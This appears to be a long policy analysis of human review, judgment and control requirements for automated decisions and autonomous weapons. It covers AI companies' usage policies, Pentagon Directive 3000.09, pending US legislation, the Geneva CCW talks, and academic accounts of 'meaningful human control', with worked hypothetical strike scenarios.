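AI companies have written their own rules for these uses. The rules apply to customers by contract, and the companies negotiate separate terms with the military.

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine, law enforcement and essential government services. The clause doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or how thorough the review must be. The natural reading is that the review must come before the decision takes effect, but the clause doesn't state this explicitly.

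Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 is the most specific of the three, because it sets both who must review a decision and when. In fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing, "a qualified professional in that field must review the content or decision" before the customer issues or finalises it. But the requirement covers only output that goes to consumers, and Anthropic has said that it does not apply between businesses. The policy sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't require the professional to look at anything besides the output.

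Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars automated decisions that materially harm individual rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains". Supervision is a looser term than review, and a person who is only on the loop arguably provides supervision.

None of the three policies sets up routine inspections of customers' reviewers. The companies can look for misuse in the traffic to their models and suspend an account, but their logs don't record what the customer does with the output. A company may be able to see that a landlord asked for rankings of 200 prospective tenants, but not whether anyone read the applications afterwards.

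### Whether the rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks requirements like these can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green's first argument, an empirical one, is that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Experiments on reviewers help show how far this is true.

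The second part of Green's argument is political. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives false reassurance, and an agency can introduce a flawed or contested system by promising that a human will make the final decision. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk who approved it. Green would shift the burden to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

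The argument is persuasive when a rule requires only a signature, which takes little effort and can excuse a lot. It is weaker when a rule sets conditions, because a court can examine whether they were met. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. Cigna's customers also sued, arguing that their insurance plans promised them a decision by a medical director, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed.

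These cases do not fully answer Green, because a court acts only if someone sues after losing a job or receiving a bill. Claimants also need evidence, and no patient could have worked out the 1.2-second average from a denial letter. Reporters found it in internal company documents. A law requiring companies to record and disclose review times and reversal rates would help claimants more than one that added another adjective to "human involvement".

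## Human judgment in the Pentagon's directive

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be "designed to allow" human judgment at "appropriate levels". The judgment is that of commanders and operators, and it concerns "the use of force". California's privacy regulations list what a human reviewer must know, read and be able to change, but the directive has no such list for commanders and operators. Its glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "state transition matrix", but not "judgment" or "appropriate". Readers have to work out what these two terms mean from the rest of the directive and from what US officials have said elsewhere.

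### The wording of the clause

The phrase "designed to allow" puts the duty on the people who design and buy the weapon. A design complies if a commander can exercise judgment when using the weapon, even if no commander ever does. Other provisions require anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, and require the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in exercising judgment. The directive comes closest to ordering people to exercise judgment where it reprints the department's AI ethical principles, under which personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI.

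"Appropriate" makes the requirement depend on the situation, and "levels" means judgment comes in degrees. The clause sets no minimum, so a weapon can comply while leaving a lot of room for judgment or only a little.

Because the clause names commanders as well as operators, the person exercising judgment may be far from the strike in distance and time. A general who approves a plan on Monday and a captain who launches the drones on Wednesday are both commanders. The directive's criteria for reviewing new weapons support this reading, since they refer to judgment in the weapon's "planning and employment processes". The judgment is also about "the use of force" rather than each target, so one decision could cover a whole night of attacks.

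### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The judgment clause hardly changed ("shall be designed" became "will be designed"). Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart, a new working group and the ethical principles, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

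Several smaller differences emerge from a comparison with the Department of Defense's original text.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and area |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles, if they don't select humans as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels; all may target only objects |
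| A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its radio link | It must not select new targets by itself | No separate rule |
| Waiver for urgent need | Can't cover the legal review | No such exception |

The 2023 text has no rule on lost links, but it still requires senior review of a drone that starts choosing its own targets when an enemy jams its radio, because that drone has an autonomous mode. The omission therefore has a limited effect, but designers must now infer from the definitions what the 2012 version plainly required them to prevent.

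The change to the waiver may not matter much either. A separate paragraph of the 2023 directive requires the armed services to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to acquire, and the waiver clause doesn't mention that paragraph.

### Testing and the senior review

A commander who decides in advance where to send an autonomous weapon relies on a prediction of what it will do. Suppose one weapon mistakes a civilian truck for a military one once in 200 encounters, and another does so once in 20. A commander might reasonably use the first near a village and refuse to use the second, but can make that judgment only if someone has tested both weapons and measured their error rates.

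The directive requires tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed, and must retest the software after changes to make sure its safety features still work. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system's algorithms on new data. The directive requires the department to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but doesn't set a maximum error rate. It adds that this requirement doesn't mean removing all risk by never firing.

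The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review most new autonomous weapons before formal development. In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

At the first review, the officials must verify that the design has the capabilities needed for appropriate human judgment. At the second, they must verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" such judgment. The second standard is stronger because it requires a demonstration, though the directive doesn't define a sufficient one. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

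The exemptions from this review cover semi-autonomous weapons, some supervised defensive weapons, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming. Exempt weapons still have to meet the judgment clause and pass the tests. The department must also record why it considers a weapon exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding.

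Congress has started to require more information about waivers of the senior review. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes a duty to notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must include the reasons, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver will last. Congress can therefore object only after the waiver has taken effect.

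### The 2026 revision and the bills in Congress

The White House's June order requires an update to the directive and an annual review of it. The directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to the CSIS think-tank report *Defining Autonomy*. No update appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the latest available. The order doesn't contain the word "judgment", so it doesn't require the department to keep or drop the clause on human judgment.

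The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, making them harder to change. According to Liang, the draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft also borrows from *S. 4682* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June and whose stated purpose is to set requirements for human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons.

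The Senate committee's wording would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgment, whereas the directive's clause requires only a design that allows it. If a commander launched a well-designed weapon without thinking, the department could breach the committee's wording while still complying with the directive's clause.

The draft also lists features that weapons must have, including human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, manual control as a fail-safe, data for the people monitoring it, and records of how it selected targets. Most of these give people control. The monitoring data can help a person judge, and the records can help an investigator later, but neither specifies what a commander should weigh. NOTUS likewise found that the bill doesn't detail what human judgment would look like.

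The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would order a revision of the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* says the revised directive would have to cover mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". The directive could then apply to the software that proposes targets to officers, which it now leaves out.

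Unless Congress enacts the Senate language, the clause remains department policy, and the department can rewrite it without a vote, provided it notifies the defence committees within 30 days and explains why.

### The American explanation in Geneva

US officials explained the clause most fully in papers for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. In an August 2018 paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), they called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between war at sea and war on land, and between functions of the same weapon. For example, an operator might need to think hard about whether to switch on a ship's missile defences, but not about the angle of the gun.

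On this view, people can exercise judgment at several points before a weapon fires. Engineers decide what kinds of object the sensor should recognise, planners choose the area and the hour, and an operator looks at the situation and activates the weapon. The Congressional Research Service describes the requirement as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not have to include manual control. Its separate note on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives an example in which someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

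The Americans also argued in 2018 that automation can serve human judgment better than manual control. They pointed out in the August paper that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends exercises little or no judgment, even if the operator can control every part of the weapon. If a commander has carefully chosen to destroy one radar, a homing missile may carry out that decision more reliably than a gunner aiming by hand.

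This is convincing for guidance, where a person has already chosen the target. It is less convincing when software chooses the target, because the weapon is not carrying out a commander's decision about that particular object. Another American paper, from March 2018, argues that automated selection can also make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. That may well be true, but a weapon could achieve these better results with very little human judgment.

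### Judgment, calculation and approval

Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, shows how judgment differs from calculation. Suppose an army wants to bomb an ammunition store, and its analysts estimate a 30% chance that a family of ten will be in the house next door, where the blast would kill them. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 × 10 = 3. A computer can calculate this, and if two analysts get different answers from the same figures, they can find out which of them made a mistake.

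The calculation doesn't determine whether three expected deaths are excessive for destroying the ammunition. A commander has to consider what the ammunition is for, whether its loss would shorten a battle or barely affect it, and whether a 30% risk of killing ten people is as bad as the certainty of killing three. Two conscientious commanders could agree on every fact and still decide differently. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor in The Hague thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh civilian harm against military advantage differently.

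Approval is different again, because it is only an act. The signature on the order looks the same whether the commander weighed all this, read only the figure of three, or never opened the file. To find out whether the commander exercised any judgment, an investigator would need to know what the commander considered and whether different facts would have changed the decision.

### Whether a machine may do the weighing

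Many opponents of autonomous weapons argue from proportionality to the conclusion that a person must decide on each attack. Human Rights Watch made a version of this argument in *Losing Humanity*. It has four premises:

1. Before an attack that may harm civilians, the attacker must decide whether the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
2. No formula can settle this, because the harm and the advantage have no common unit, so it takes judgment.
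3. Only a person can exercise that judgment.
4. The person must exercise it on the facts of the particular attack.

If all four are true, nobody may leave the weighing to a weapon that picks its targets after launch.

The first premise is settled law, but it is too narrow to support the conclusion. A torpedo fired at a warship in mid-ocean, or an interceptor aimed at a missile over open water, will usually put no civilians at risk, so there is no civilian harm to weigh. It is also unclear how much counts as one attack. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of isolated parts. If one attack can include 50 strikes, one person's judgment might cover all of them.

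Critics of the second premise can point out that institutions routinely use numbers to compare unlike things. Health services in effect put a price on an extra year of life when they decide which drugs to fund. Armies set casualty limits too. Sources in Abraham's *'Lavender'* investigation said that the Israeli army had allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Software could easily apply such a limit, but someone had to choose 15 rather than 5 or none, with no measurement of which was right. The limit is also the same whether the militant is about to fire a rocket or is asleep at home. So the premise holds for setting the limit, but a machine can apply it if we accept that it will ignore whatever the limit leaves out.

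People disagree most about the third premise. Current AI models can write a reasoned comparison of civilian harm and military advantage, and they don't get tired or frightened. Even advocates of human judgment acknowledge how badly soldiers can perform. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins its case for human judgment with a Ranger platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan.

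Whether this refutes the premise depends on why human judgment matters. One possible reason is that people make better decisions. The premise is then a claim about performance, and tests could show that it is false for some tasks or will become false. Another is that someone who can grasp what a death means should make the decision to kill, which a better machine wouldn't change. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand appears to take the second view, telling NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Anyone who holds this view has to accept that keeping the decision with a human could lead to more deaths if the machine really is more accurate. Many people would accept some additional deaths for this reason, but probably not an unlimited number.

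The fourth premise is too strong. The law judges commanders on the harm they expected, given the information reasonably available to them when they decided, and planners have always decided before the shell lands. The important factor is how much can change between the decision and the strike. A planner who sends a missile at a bridge can picture the attack fairly well, but one who sends a drone to hunt for vehicles across a city for six hours can't, because its attacks depend on who drives past.

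The argument therefore supports a narrower rule than requiring a person to approve every shot. People must set the values, and they must not launch a weapon into situations too varied for them to have weighed in advance. This rule would prohibit the hunt across the city but permit many defensive weapons.

### A missile already in flight

An invented case shows how judgment differs from control. At six in the evening, a planning staff chooses as a target a ministry building that the enemy uses as a headquarters. The staff studies the building for two hours and judges that two cleaners may be inside at night. It weighs the risk to them against the value of the headquarters, and sets the strike for 1:15 a.m., when the neighbouring offices will be empty. At midnight, a ship 1,100 kilometres away fires a cruise missile, which flies at 880 kilometres an hour and takes 75 minutes to reach the building.

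At half past twelve, 40 people from a bombed street take shelter in the basement. An officer watching a drone's video feed sees them arrive but can't recall or redirect the missile, because this one has no link for doing so.

By most standards the staff exercised judgment well, weighing the right things on the information they had. After midnight nobody had control. The officer watching the video could judge that the strike had become excessive, but couldn't act on it. The Pentagon would class the missile as semi-autonomous because people selected its target, and the design allowed judgment before launch. The directive's limits on time and area wouldn't help either, since the missile reaches the right place at the right minute.

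Some cruise missiles can change course in flight, and with one of these the officer could have saved the people in the basement. A rule that requires only judgment gives an army no particular reason to pay for this capability, unless officials decide that judgment in this kind of attack is "appropriate" only when the missile can be redirected.

### Judgment exercised upstream

The freedom to exercise judgment early also makes it easier to comply in name only. Suppose the commander of the invented targeting cell removes the three reviewers and connects the software directly to armed drones. It still finds 400 targets a day, and one in ten is still wrong. The commander says a colonel exercised human judgment at the start of the month, in a three-hour meeting that set two thresholds. The software must be at least 90% confident in a target, and the expected civilian deaths from a strike must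 not exceed five.

In 30 days the drones attack 12,000 targets, 1,200 of them in error. The colonel's three hours average 0.9 seconds per target, though that figure is a little unfair because a general rule doesn't need fresh thought each time it is applied. The colonel didn't know about any of the 1,200 errors and didn't weigh the value of any particular target. The software applies the same limit of five acceptable deaths to a field kitchen and an army headquarters.

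Whether this is nominal compliance depends on what happened in the meeting. If the colonel accepted the manufacturer's default settings without asking about error rates, the compliance was nominal, because the drones hit the same targets they would have hit without the colonel. A different colonel might have looked at 500 test cases, noticed that the software often confuses clinics with warehouses, and barred strikes near any known medical building. That colonel would have exercised real judgment and changed what the drones attacked, although only by setting a policy. Neither colonel decided whether any particular strike was worth the deaths it would cause.

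A system like this would be an autonomous weapon and would have to go through the senior review. The officials could refuse it on the grounds that three hours a month is not an appropriate level of human judgment for bombing houses, but the clause's wording would also allow them to approve it.

### Flexible or undefined

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects to that latitude. It welcomed the new directive's recognition that human judgment matters, and considers such judgment essential for complying with international humanitarian law. But it criticised the department for repeating the 2012 phrase without clarifying it. The department could, for example, have said whether judgment must extend to individual targets or how recent it must be. Liang likewise writes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

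The defence is that one rule has to cover very different weapons. If the directive required two minutes of thought per target, a ship couldn't defend itself against a salvo of missiles. If it required only the second or two that the crew can spare, it would be useless for planned air strikes. Separate rules for each type of weapon would avoid this, but the department would have to keep rewriting them as the weapons changed.

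Flexible standards are also common in law. Drivers, for example, must take "reasonable care". No statute lists what that involves on every road, but courts have applied the standard to thousands of accidents and published their reasons, so drivers and insurers can predict fairly well what it requires. The Pentagon's standard has no such body of cases. The department's officials decide what is appropriate, and they don't have to publish their reasons.

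The department could keep the flexible wording and still answer much of the objection. Its officials already have to verify that each weapon they review allows appropriate judgment, and they can hardly do so without some idea of what would be appropriate for that weapon. They could write down who must decide, on what information and how long before the strike. Some of this would have to stay secret, but the department could include it in the annual report Congress already receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which the law requires until the end of 2029.

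## Human control over a system and its effects

Human control over a system consists of being able to anticipate what it will do, limit it, and stop it. In a hypothetical cruise-missile attack on a ministry, the planning staff could anticipate what the missile would do and limit it, but nobody could stop it when 40 people took shelter in the basement.

A commander's abilities to predict, limit and stop a weapon can partly make up for one another. If the weapon is confined to an empty stretch of sea, the commander may never need to stop it. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will do needs tight limits on it, a quick way to stop it, or preferably both. But a stop switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the weapon should be doing, because they can't tell when to press it.

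### The weapon and its effects

A person can control a weapon without controlling its effects, and the other way round. A pilot may steer a bomb into a power station without knowing that the station powers the pumps that supply a hospital with water. A soldier can't steer a bullet after firing it, but on an empty range can predict almost exactly what it will hit.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL, asks for human control over a weapon's effects. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate told the Geneva group's session of August and September 2026 that people must control what the weapon does in the circumstances of a specific attack. The delegate said that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself.

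The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) bases the need for human control over a weapon's effects on existing rules. Distinction and proportionality concern whom and what an attack will hurt, and the law also bans weapons whose effects the attacker can't limit. Someone has to apply these rules to each attack. But the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the particular object that will trigger a strike, and probably won't know exactly when or where the strike will happen. The ICRC concludes that when users activate the weapon, they must judge every strike it could make, across the whole area where it operates and for as long as it stays active.

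Nobody can anticipate a weapon's effects unless the number of possible outcomes is small, so the ICRC wants strict limits. One limit is on the type of target, because a tank remains a military objective but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. Users also need to know how darkness, bad weather and enemy decoys affect the weapon's sensors. The ICRC compares using a weapon without knowing this to "blind firing". It also doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm of drones whose behaviour emerges from their interactions.

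A rule requiring human control over a weapon's effects leaves armies free to choose how they achieve it, whether by steering the weapon, fencing off the area or picking a smaller warhead. But it is harder for an inspector to verify that a commander anticipated the effects of an attack than to check that a weapon has a stop button. In a submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC said the principle of human control should guide a treaty on autonomous weapons even if the text doesn't list human control as a requirement.

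### How control became "meaningful"

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. It said that letting an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its sensor data, without human authorisation, would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law.

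The campaign group Article 36 pointed out the mismatch. The group takes its name from the article of Additional Protocol I that requires legal reviews of new weapons. A human always sets some parameters for a mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a weak sense. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

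- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for proposing each target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- Action: a human operator does something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The list doesn't include an ability to stop the attack. It also depends on the words "individual attacks", which many people soon dropped. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noted the resulting confusion in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*. Without those words, "meaningful human control" could mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions, or over each attack.

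In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, proposed a much stricter standard. A commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to quickly suspend or abort the attack.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) objected that almost no weapon in history would meet a strict test of human control. Nobody can call back a stone from a sling, and soldiers have fired at places they couldn't fully see since at least the invention of the catapult. Horowitz and Scharre looked at weapons already in use and identified three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that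 they are acting lawfully. Third, developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre were then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that revised Directive 3000.09.

This version allows division of labour, since a pilot may rely on a target that other people have checked. It still excludes a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, because that person fires the weapon without knowing anything about the attack. Horowitz and Scharre did not require an ability to abort. They were also cautious about their definition. In an April statement, CNAS (2015) took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

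A year later, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, proposed a weaker version of the ability to stop a system. They asked for "a potential for timely intervention", which could come from a person or from another automated system. They also wanted the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and to fail without causing a catastrophe. Designers, commanders and courts would all contribute to control, before, during and after an attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also treats predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful control.

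Roff and Moyes also tried to limit what counts as a single attack. If one "attack" could last a week and cover a province, a single order at the start would satisfy any rule requiring human control over attacks. They therefore placed control at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgment, and ruled out weapons that move from one attack to the next without a new human order. They admitted that the law doesn't define how large or long an attack may be.

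The size of the area searched and the length of the search matter even if the weapon stays the same, as Article 36 (2016) argued. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a military one, and that two civilian trucks an hour pass through each square kilometre it searches. In one hour over 10 square kilometres, it encounters 20 civilian trucks, and the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.1. In six hours over 100 square kilometres, it encounters 1,200, and the expected number is 6. The commander of the longer mission can predict roughly how many civilian trucks the drone will hit, but not which ones or who will be near them.

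### Why some states rejected the phrase

*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* complains that the concept is vague and that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague until states spell out the control they have in mind. The reply is fair, since the Pentagon's "appropriate" has the same weakness. Article 36 also suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because no state had invented it.

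A more substantial disagreement concerns the phrase's legal status. According to Horowitz and Scharre, some people see meaningful human control as a way to ensure that armies comply with existing law. Others see it as an additional rule, so that a weapon could satisfy distinction and proportionality and still be illegal. Many supporters of a ban proposed the requirement because they expected autonomous weapons to fail it, so a government that wanted to keep such weapons had good reason to reject the phrase, however carefully it was defined. In Geneva in 2026, Israel's delegate was still objecting that judgment and control are possible means of complying with the law, not rules in themselves.

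The phrase is still used despite this. On 18 November 2026 the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Politicians also use "control" far more broadly. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned of systems that improve themselves without human direction. His demand covers AI as a whole and doesn't specify who must be able to stop which system.

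### Tracking and tracing

The policy papers list elements of control but offer little theory of why these amount to control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of how people control their own actions. On that account, a person controls what they do if their decision-making is their own and would respond to good reasons for doing something else. The paper turns this account into two conditions for machines.

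Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Imagine that an army sends an armed drone to destroy artillery near a village, and the commander wants to spare the villagers. A family then takes shelter beside one of the guns, which the commander would consider a reason to hold fire. If the drone recognises guns but not people, it fires anyway, and tracking fails. Tracking would succeed if the drone broke off when it detected people nearby. It would also succeed if observers on a hill saw the family and called the drone off, because the "system" includes the people and procedures around the machine.

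Suppose the drone does detect people and break off its attack. Its chief engineer knows the camera misses anyone standing under trees, but assumes the army will use the drone only in deserts and feels no responsibility for what happens elsewhere. The commander accepts responsibility for any deaths but believes the camera detects everyone. Neither has both parts of the understanding that tracing requires, so the condition fails even if the drone harms nobody that day.

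Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike or watch the drone. An unattended machine may meet both conditions, and direct manual control does not guarantee that they are met. This fits the ICRC's emphasis on effects, and the conditions apply equally well to cars or to software that handles loan applications.

The main objection is that the conditions are hard to measure. It isn't obvious whose reasons count if the commander would accept a risk that the army's lawyers would refuse. No machine responds to every reason a decent person might have, and the theory sets no threshold for how many are enough. A log of who pressed a button doesn't show whether that person understood their moral role.

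Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio made the theory somewhat more practical in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), which studies cars that switch between human and automated driving. They arranged people's reasons by how close each is to the car's behaviour, from a driver's intention to brake, through a plan to get home, to society's interest in safe roads. Engineers can then ask which of these reasons the car responds to.

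Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control*, translated the conditions into four properties for designers:

- The designers state explicitly in which situations the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds.
- The people and the machine work from compatible pictures of the task and of each other.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
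- Each action of the machine has an explicit link to a person who is aware of being responsible.

An auditor could check much of this from design documents and trials, and would probably catch both the engineer's assumption about deserts and the commander's mistake about the camera. But the properties don't determine whose reasons should take priority when they conflict, which is a moral and political question that better measurement can't resolve.

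### A ship's last defence against missiles

Any definition of control has to account for close-in weapon systems, which navies have used for decades. The American Phalanx combines a radar, a computer and a rapid-fire gun. In automatic mode, it detects an approaching object, calculates from the object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship and, if so, fires without an operator's approval.

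At least 30 countries had supervised autonomous defences for ships, vehicles or bases by 2015, according to Horowitz and Scharre. Crews control such a system by setting the rules for engaging targets, deciding when to switch it on, and watching it so that they can turn it off.

The crew of a ship with such a gun can usually anticipate what it will shoot at, because few civilian objects fly low and fast towards a warship. They can also keep tight limits on where and when it fires, because it reaches only about a kilometre and a half and they can save automatic mode for when they expect an attack. They are much less able to stop it. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so a supervisor could hardly veto the current engagement, though they might prevent the next one. Singapore raised much the same problem about air defence in Geneva, when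 other states proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation.

The Robot Arms Control committee's standard would prohibit this gun because nobody has time to deliberate on each target. Horowitz and Scharre's standard allows it. Their standard is better in this case because the crew decided in advance that the gun should shoot down anything approaching the ship in a certain way, and its effects normally match that decision.

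Control over a system does not always bring control over its effects. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, though nobody was hurt. Each ship's defence did roughly what its designers intended, but the crews had not anticipated how the two would interact. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists unforeseen interactions between weapons among the risks of autonomy.

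Control over a weapon's effects also depends on where it is used. When American forces later used Phalanx guns to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars, rounds that missed could have fallen on houses instead of into the sea. The land version therefore fires ammunition that destroys itself in the air. Operators had much the same control over the gun as at sea, but needed different ammunition to control its effects.

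A ship's close-in defence gun is a poor precedent for a drone that searches for and attacks trucks over land. The ICRC observes that militaries today mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, keep civilians away or choose places without them, and supervise almost all of the weapons in real time. It also sees militaries starting to use them against more kinds of targets and in more situations, for example with loitering munitions for offensive use. Each change removes some of the limits that make the ship's gun acceptable.

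### Sixty seconds to stop a strike

Whether people can stop a strike often depends on how much time they have. In a hypothetical case, a drone's munition hits 60 seconds after the drone selects a target. An operator watching the video needs 20 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 25 to decide what to do, and the abort signal takes 10 seconds to arrive. These steps take 55 seconds in total, so the operator has control, with five seconds to spare.

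Suppose the video reaches the operator ten seconds late. The total rises to 65 seconds, and the signal arrives five seconds after the explosion. An inspector who pressed the stop button on a test range would still see the drone abort, but the button is useless for this strike, so it meets a requirement of control only in name. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) warns against treating a means of deactivation as a solution in itself.

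The time operators take varies. If it averages 55 seconds and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten seconds, about 31% of abort signals will arrive too late even without the video delay, and about 69% will with it. A designer who wants the button to work nearly every time has to plan for slow reactions as well as average ones.

The margin also disappears if the operator has to supervise two drones. Suppose both drones select a target at the same moment, the video has no delay, and the operator notices both problems after 20 seconds but must decide on them one at a time. The first abort signal arrives after 55 seconds. The operator finishes the second decision after 70 seconds, and that signal arrives after 80 seconds, which is 20 seconds too late.

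The army could make the drone circle for another 30 seconds before it attacks. Both signals would then arrive in time, but the target would also have longer to escape. If the army can't wait that long, it has to rely on anticipating and limiting what the drone will do, for instance by sending it only where it is very unlikely to find civilians.

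## Judgment and control in the Geneva weapons talks

In 2026, governments in Geneva disagreed about whether an army controls a drone it has no time to stop, if someone chose where to send it and what it may attack. The GGE, the expert group that meets there, had spent three years drafting "a set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons, leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The group works by consensus, so any of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block a text.

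In December 2025, the main phrase in the group's draft was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group changed this to "control and human judgment" in the report it adopted on 4 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists that report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

### The measures in the December draft

The December draft by the GGE on LAWS didn't define judgment or control. Instead it listed measures through which states "should ensure" both:

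- The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
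- People can deactivate the weapon in time, and/or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The first measure is mostly about judgment and the others are about control. The "and/or" in the fourth matters a lot because a drone that disables itself after six hours would satisfy it even if nobody could stop the drone sooner. A separate provision prohibited using an autonomous weapon at all if its effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

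*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reported "cautious optimism" in January, after the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, showed observers changes to the draft. The term "context-appropriate" was later dropped from the draft. The United States had objected to it but was willing to spell out what the context includes. By the final session, the draft had a separate paragraph on the factors to consider, such as the operational context and the capabilities of the weapon system as a whole.

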